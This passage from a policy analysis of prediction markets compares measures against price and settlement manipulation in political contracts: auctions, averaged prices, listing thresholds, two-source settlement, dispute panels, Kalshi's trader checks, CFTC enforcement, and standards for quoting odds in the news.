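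A trading halt triggered by price jumps can be set off by real news. If a candidate withdraws, the halt keeps the old price on the screen when most people are looking at it. A propagandist could also trigger a halt just before a televised debate to keep a manipulated price on display. The exchange would need to mark the price as suspended or go back to showing the price from before the jump.

Regular batch auctions run on a schedule, such as every minute or every hour, so they need no trigger. Everyone whose order goes through in the same auction gets the same price, so a program that reacts to a poll within seconds has no advantage over a person who telephones the pollster first. An hourly auction would also bring together traders in a small contract who would otherwise arrive at different times, though they would have to wait to trade. Stock exchanges have long used auctions and trading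 halts, but there appears to be no published test of either on political contracts.

### Averaged prices

Free Systems also suggests that broadcasters show a time-weighted or volume-weighted average instead of the last trade. In a thin contract, a manipulator can move these two averages by very different amounts. Suppose 20 contracts have changed hands in the past hour, all at 50 cents, when someone buys 501 contracts at an average of 52.7 cents and pushes the price to 55. The volume-weighted average for the hour is 52.6 cents, because the manipulator supplied nearly all the volume. If the push came five minutes before the end of the hour, the time-weighted average is 50.4 cents.

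A time-weighted average dampens pushes that other traders quickly undo, so it mainly protects busy contracts. Averaging over an hour or a day would barely have dampened the pushes on Manifold, which lasted for weeks. An average also lags behind real events. If a candidate withdraws and her price drops from 60 cents to 2, the hourly average ten minutes later is still about 50. A broadcaster would have to show the current price beside the average.

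Nobody has tested publishing average prices, but Polymarket has tried settling contracts on them. After its five-minute Bitcoin contracts switched to an average price in August 2026, profits almost vanished for the wallets that Dai and colleagues had classified as manipulators. Late pushes against the favoured side no longer won more often than in normal windows. The manipulators could have adapted by spreading their Bitcoin orders over the whole minute, but Dai and colleagues found no sign of this.

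The averaging rule may not explain the whole decline in manipulation. Bloomberg had reported the study on 15 July, about three weeks before the change, so some manipulators may have stopped because they knew people were watching. Still, the timing fits the rule well, and so does a second comparison. Polymarket's fifteen-minute Bitcoin contracts settled in the same way as the five-minute ones, but order flow on Binance in the last ten seconds rose by about 7% for the fifteen-minute contracts, compared with 50% for the five-minute ones. Longer contracts give ordinary trading more time to decide the result.

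Averaging prices may not be enough to protect political contracts that settle on another contract's price. The 2024 side bet on Kamala Harris depended on who led for most of a three-hour period. This ruled out a last-second push, but traders still bet heavily to move the price. Where few people trade, an average might need to cover several days, and it might be better not to list the contract at all.

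### Which contracts an exchange should list

An exchange could refuse to list any contract whose price would move five points on, say, $2,000 of trading. That rule would exclude most of the small congressional markets, since $100 was enough to move them that far.

A rule requiring a minimum depth of orders would need a grace period for new contracts, which start with no orders, or a firm that agrees to quote prices from the first day. A manipulator could meet the minimum by posting large orders and cancelling them whenever somebody wanted to trade, so the exchange would have to measure depth at random moments over several days.

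Closing a contract that falls below the minimum would hurt the people who hold it. A milder version would let trading continue but remove the percentage from the page, so a campaign would have no headline figure to post. This would reduce the information available about small races, where polls are rare and a good price would be most useful, but a price based on five people's bets provides little information.

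The CFTC has made it a little harder for exchanges to list many similar contracts at once. Unchained's *CFTC warns exchanges against template-style self-certifications for event contracts* reports on a staff letter of 24 July 2026 about filings that cover many variations of a contract. Staff complained that these filings make it hard to tell whether an exchange has properly assessed each contract's settlement method and data sources. An exchange that wants to list a turnout bracket for every district may now have to do more paperwork.

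Other proposals concern contracts that one person can decide. CoinDesk's *If one trader can force the outcome of a prediction market*, an opinion piece, argues that exchanges should never list a contract whose outcome a single trader can cheaply bring about. CFTC staff have gone part of the way. Randall (2026), in *CFTC warns prediction market exchanges on 'mention markets'*, reports that an advisory of 22 September treats contracts on a named person's words, attendance or physical contact with someone as presumptively open to manipulation. An exchange can still list one if it shows that its safeguards are adequate. Staff will consider four questions:

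- Is the person under legal, professional or fiduciary duties that would deter them from manipulating the outcome?
- Could somebody else manipulate the outcome by putting pressure on them?
- Can outsiders verify what the person did, and will the public be paying attention?
- Has the exchange designed its surveillance and position controls for this particular contract, for example by using public records to identify insiders?

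The outcome of a contract on whether a House candidate will withdraw by Friday would be easy to verify, because a withdrawal is public. But it would be easy to manipulate, because few duties prevent a candidate from waiting until Monday, and a donor with a bet could ask for the delay.

The advisory followed the CFTC's first manipulation case over a prediction market. George Santos, a former congressman, had traded a contract on whether he would attend the 2026 State of the Union address while posting misleading statements on social media. His posts could move the price, and he could determine the payout by choosing whether to attend. He settled in July, giving up $17,570 in profits, paying a $17,500 penalty and accepting a three-year trading ban.

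A complete ban on outcomes that one person controls would remove some useful contracts, such as whether a president will veto a bill or how a senator will vote. The word "cheaply" in CoinDesk's rule is meant to allow these. A senator who changes a vote to win a bet could lose support at the next election, while someone who adds a word to a speech risks nothing. But the exchange has to weigh that risk against the possible winnings, which grow with market depth, so a contract that is safe with $800 in it may be unsafe with $8 million.

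### Making settlement harder to falsify

Contract rules could require two independent sources to agree before a contract settles. The Myrnohrad contract, which settled on an overnight edit to one think tank's map, allowed a second map only if the first was unavailable. Under a two-source rule, the edit alone could not have settled it. Independence matters because several polling aggregators accepted Wedgewood's invented polls, so a contract that needed two aggregators to agree could still have settled on false numbers.

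Requiring more sources to settle a contract also means more disagreements, which the rules must cover. Paying both sides 50 cents when sources disagree would encourage manipulation, even though it looks fair. Someone who bought "Yes" contracts at 2 cents would get back 25 times their money by creating a disagreement, which may be easier than falsifying a result. It would be safer to wait for the sources to agree, or to settle at the average price from before the dispute.

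A waiting period before payout gives people time to notice an error. A three-day wait would probably have prevented the Myrnohrad payout, since the think tank disowned the edit within that time. At 4% annual interest, holding back $100 for three days costs the winner about 3 cents, although traders who want the money for their next bet would object to the delay more than to losing 3 cents.

A waiting period before a contract settles also gives bettors more time to pressure a source. Emanuel Fabian, the Israeli journalist whose report decided a contract on an Iranian strike, received threats while the result was still in dispute. Markets could reduce this risk by accepting a correction during the waiting period only if a second source supports it. A threatened reporter could then truthfully reply that changing the story would not by itself change the payout.

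The exchange should also halt trading during a dispute. Most of the money that gave people a reason to threaten Fabian came in after the missile fell. Halting trading would prevent people from selling, but it would also stop the amount at stake from growing.

Reversible rulings would help correct errors discovered after settlement, but only if the winnings can still be recovered. A licensed exchange could hold disputed winnings in customers' accounts for a week, but a trader on a blockchain can move the money within minutes of a payout. Polymarket admitted that its contract on a Ukrainian minerals deal had settled too early but still refused refunds. To correct such mistakes, a venue would need to delay payment or keep a reserve to compensate the losing side.

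UMA, Polymarket's oracle, lets holders of its token vote on disputes even if they have bets on the result. A panel with no stake in the result could decide disputes instead. Its members would declare that they hold no contracts on the question, receive the same fee whatever they decide, and publish their reasons. The exchange could draw them at random from a larger pool so that nobody knew in advance whom to bribe. It would be better for an outside body to appoint them, though, because the exchange might be tempted to choose a pool that favoured its biggest customers.

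Panels would be affordable for large contracts, since traders dispute only about 1% of Polymarket's proposed outcomes. For a contract with $300 at stake, any panel would cost more than the bets are worth. An exchange could pay for panels out of a listing budget, which would give it a reason to write clear rules and list fewer contracts. None of these settlement rules has had a controlled test. The case for them comes from asking what would have prevented a few past failures.

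### Checking who trades

In June 2026, Kalshi began giving proposed markets a risk score and asking traders in the riskier ones where they work. Kalshi says the score covers six things: links to confidential company information, how much one person or small group controls the outcome, the market's importance, regulatory problems, insiders who have no legal duty to keep quiet, and national security. It may refuse to list a less important market with a high score. The announcement gives no weights or cut-offs, so outsiders can't work out which political contracts Kalshi would reject.

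Kalshi's employment check is limited because it relies largely on customers answering truthfully. *Kalshi to collect employment info from customers trading in some high-risk markets* (Sweet, 2026) reports that Kalshi will use the information only if it sees suspicious activity, and Quartz (2026) adds that it does not plan to cross-check the answers routinely. A campaign worker who lies on the form can trade until something else attracts attention. The false answer would still help investigators afterwards, as evidence that the trader knew they were breaking the rules.

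ABC News' *Kalshi says it's introducing new security measures to combat insider trading* (2026) reports that Kalshi expected to apply the checks to some events tied to corporate performance or national security, so it is unclear how often they would cover a House race. Such checks target people who know or control the outcome. A propagandist needs no inside knowledge to buy contracts at a loss, and a supporter with an ordinary job would pass.

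Kalshi reported more than 150 investigations, more than 100 blocked trades, over 20 referrals to law enforcement and five disciplinary actions in the first quarter of 2026. People outside the company can't tell how many insiders traded without being blocked. The figures also predate the June changes, so they don't measure the effect of those changes. Venable's *Kalshi and Polymarket Move to Curb Insider Trading Amid Regulatory Scrutiny* (2026) describes new limits on insiders that both companies announced in March, and the blocked trades may partly reflect those earlier rules.

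Published enforcement shows traders what the exchange looks for and how it punishes violations. According to A&O Shearman's *CFTC Enforcement Advisory on Prediction Market Trading* (2026), one candidate who traded $200 on their own race received a five-year suspension and a $2,000 penalty, ten times the stake. Santos's penalty was about equal to his profit. If the CFTC catches such traders less than half the time, a penalty equal to profit leaves them ahead on average, apart from the ban and the embarrassment. The agency's enforcement division is also small. Randall quotes a former enforcement director's estimate that it has under 100 staff, and the CFTC has licensed 12 new exchanges since January 2025.

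Rules that bar certain people from trading are easier to enforce than rules that require proof of intent, because the exchange needs to show only who the trader was. Akin's *CFTC Targets George Santos for Manipulative Trading in State of the Union* notes that some exchanges bar anyone who can influence an event from trading on it, whether or not they use that influence.

Public trade data lets people outside the exchange help find problems. Dai and colleagues posted the first version of their paper, based on Polymarket's public trade records, on 30 June 2026, and Polymarket announced the new settlement method a month later. They do not claim that their paper caused the change, but in no other case is the link between public data and a fix so close.

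Kalshi could let researchers trace a single trader's orders by publishing its trades with a random code for each account. Rothschild and Sethi needed only anonymous account numbers to identify Trader B's orders on Intrade. The objection is that traders would copy successful accounts as soon as they bought, which would reduce the profit from research and so weaken the incentive to correct prices. Publishing the codes a month after settlement would prevent most of this copying, but it would be too late to warn anyone before the election. While a contract is trading, the exchange could show how concentrated its holdings are, for example by reporting that one account holds 40% of the "Yes" side. Free Systems recommends publishing measures of depth, concentration and unusual trading without identifying anyone.

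### Quoting odds in the news

Propagandists manipulate prices to get publicity, so editors can make manipulation less rewarding without any change to the market. Free Systems proposes that broadcasters set a liquidity floor and ignore contracts below it. It contrasts JD Vance's 2028 contract on Kalshi, where a three-cent push would have taken about $30,000, with Kalshi's contract on the 2028 Ohio Senate race. The Ohio market had a much wider gap between bids and offers and far fewer contracts on sale, so a small sum would have moved its price a long way. Free Systems would report the Vance price but not the Ohio price.

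Editors who do quote a price could let readers judge it by also reporting the venue, the wording of the contract, the time, the volume and the depth. A report on the House primary used earlier might read: "At 3pm on Tuesday, traders on Kalshi gave her a 50% chance of winning the June primary. The contract had drawn $9,000 in trades, and about $260 would have been enough to push the price to 55%." The $260 figure matters most because volume is a poor guide to depth.

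The time matters because, as Ibrahim and Zaki point out, a published article usually stays as it was when the odds move back. A newsroom that later learned that someone had pushed the price could correct the figure, as it would with a faulty poll. Free Systems also advises comparing the price with polls and looking for manipulation when the two diverge sharply. That comparison isn't possible in a primary with no reliable polls, which is another reason to leave small contracts out.

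The exact wording would help readers avoid mistaking odds for vote shares, which was a risk during the Los Angeles count. Exchanges could also help, since the CFTC has already told them to display prices clearly. Law360's *CFTC Warns Gambling-Style Prices Mislead Contracts Traders* reports that the agency warned against prices that look like gambling odds.

These standards require a sentence or two of text and some space on a television graphic. They may be awkward for a network sponsored by an exchange, because a note that $260 could move the price would reflect badly on the sponsor. They also don't bind candidates, who can post whatever chart they like. An exchange could address this by printing the depth on the chart images that users download and share. Nobody appears to have tested whether readers trust a price less when they see how little money is behind it.

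### The measures compared

| Measure | Pushing the price with money | Misleading traders | Settlement manipulation | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subsidised depth | Raises the cash needed | Helps if believers' money doesn't grow too | Raises the possible winnings | The sponsor's maximum loss is proved; the effect on manipulators is untested |
| Position limits | Stop rich individuals in deep markets | Cap the profit per account | Cap the profit per account | Weak: capped venues look accurate but list different questions |
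| Halts and auctions | Help if other traders arrive in time | Help against reports that someone can quickly deny | No effect | Argued, with some doubt from past cases |
| Time-averaged published prices | Hide short pushes | Little effect | No effect | Argued only |
| Time-averaged settlement prices | Remove one motive for a push | No effect | Strong, for contracts that settle on a price | Good, from Bitcoin contracts |
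| Minimum depth for listing | Removes the cheapest targets | Removes the smallest markets | Little effect | Argued; data show that many contracts would fail |
| No outcomes that one person can cheaply decide | No effect | Removes cases like Santos's | Strong | Argued, with one CFTC case in support |
| Two sources, a waiting period, no trading during disputes | No effect | Little effect | Strong | Hindsight from a few disputes |
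| Reversible rulings and disinterested panels | No effect | No effect | Help where a vote or an exchange decides | Argued only |
| Identity and employment checks | Help investigators afterwards | Help investigators afterwards | Screen out some insiders | Kalshi's own counts, from before the June changes |
| Published enforcement | Some deterrence | Some deterrence | Some deterrence | Individual cases; no measure of deterrence |
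| Open trade data | Lets outsiders find suspicious accounts | Lets outsiders see who profited | Helped expose the Bitcoin pushes | One strong example |
| Depth and wording quoted beside the odds | Lowers the publicity value | Little effect | No effect | Argued only |
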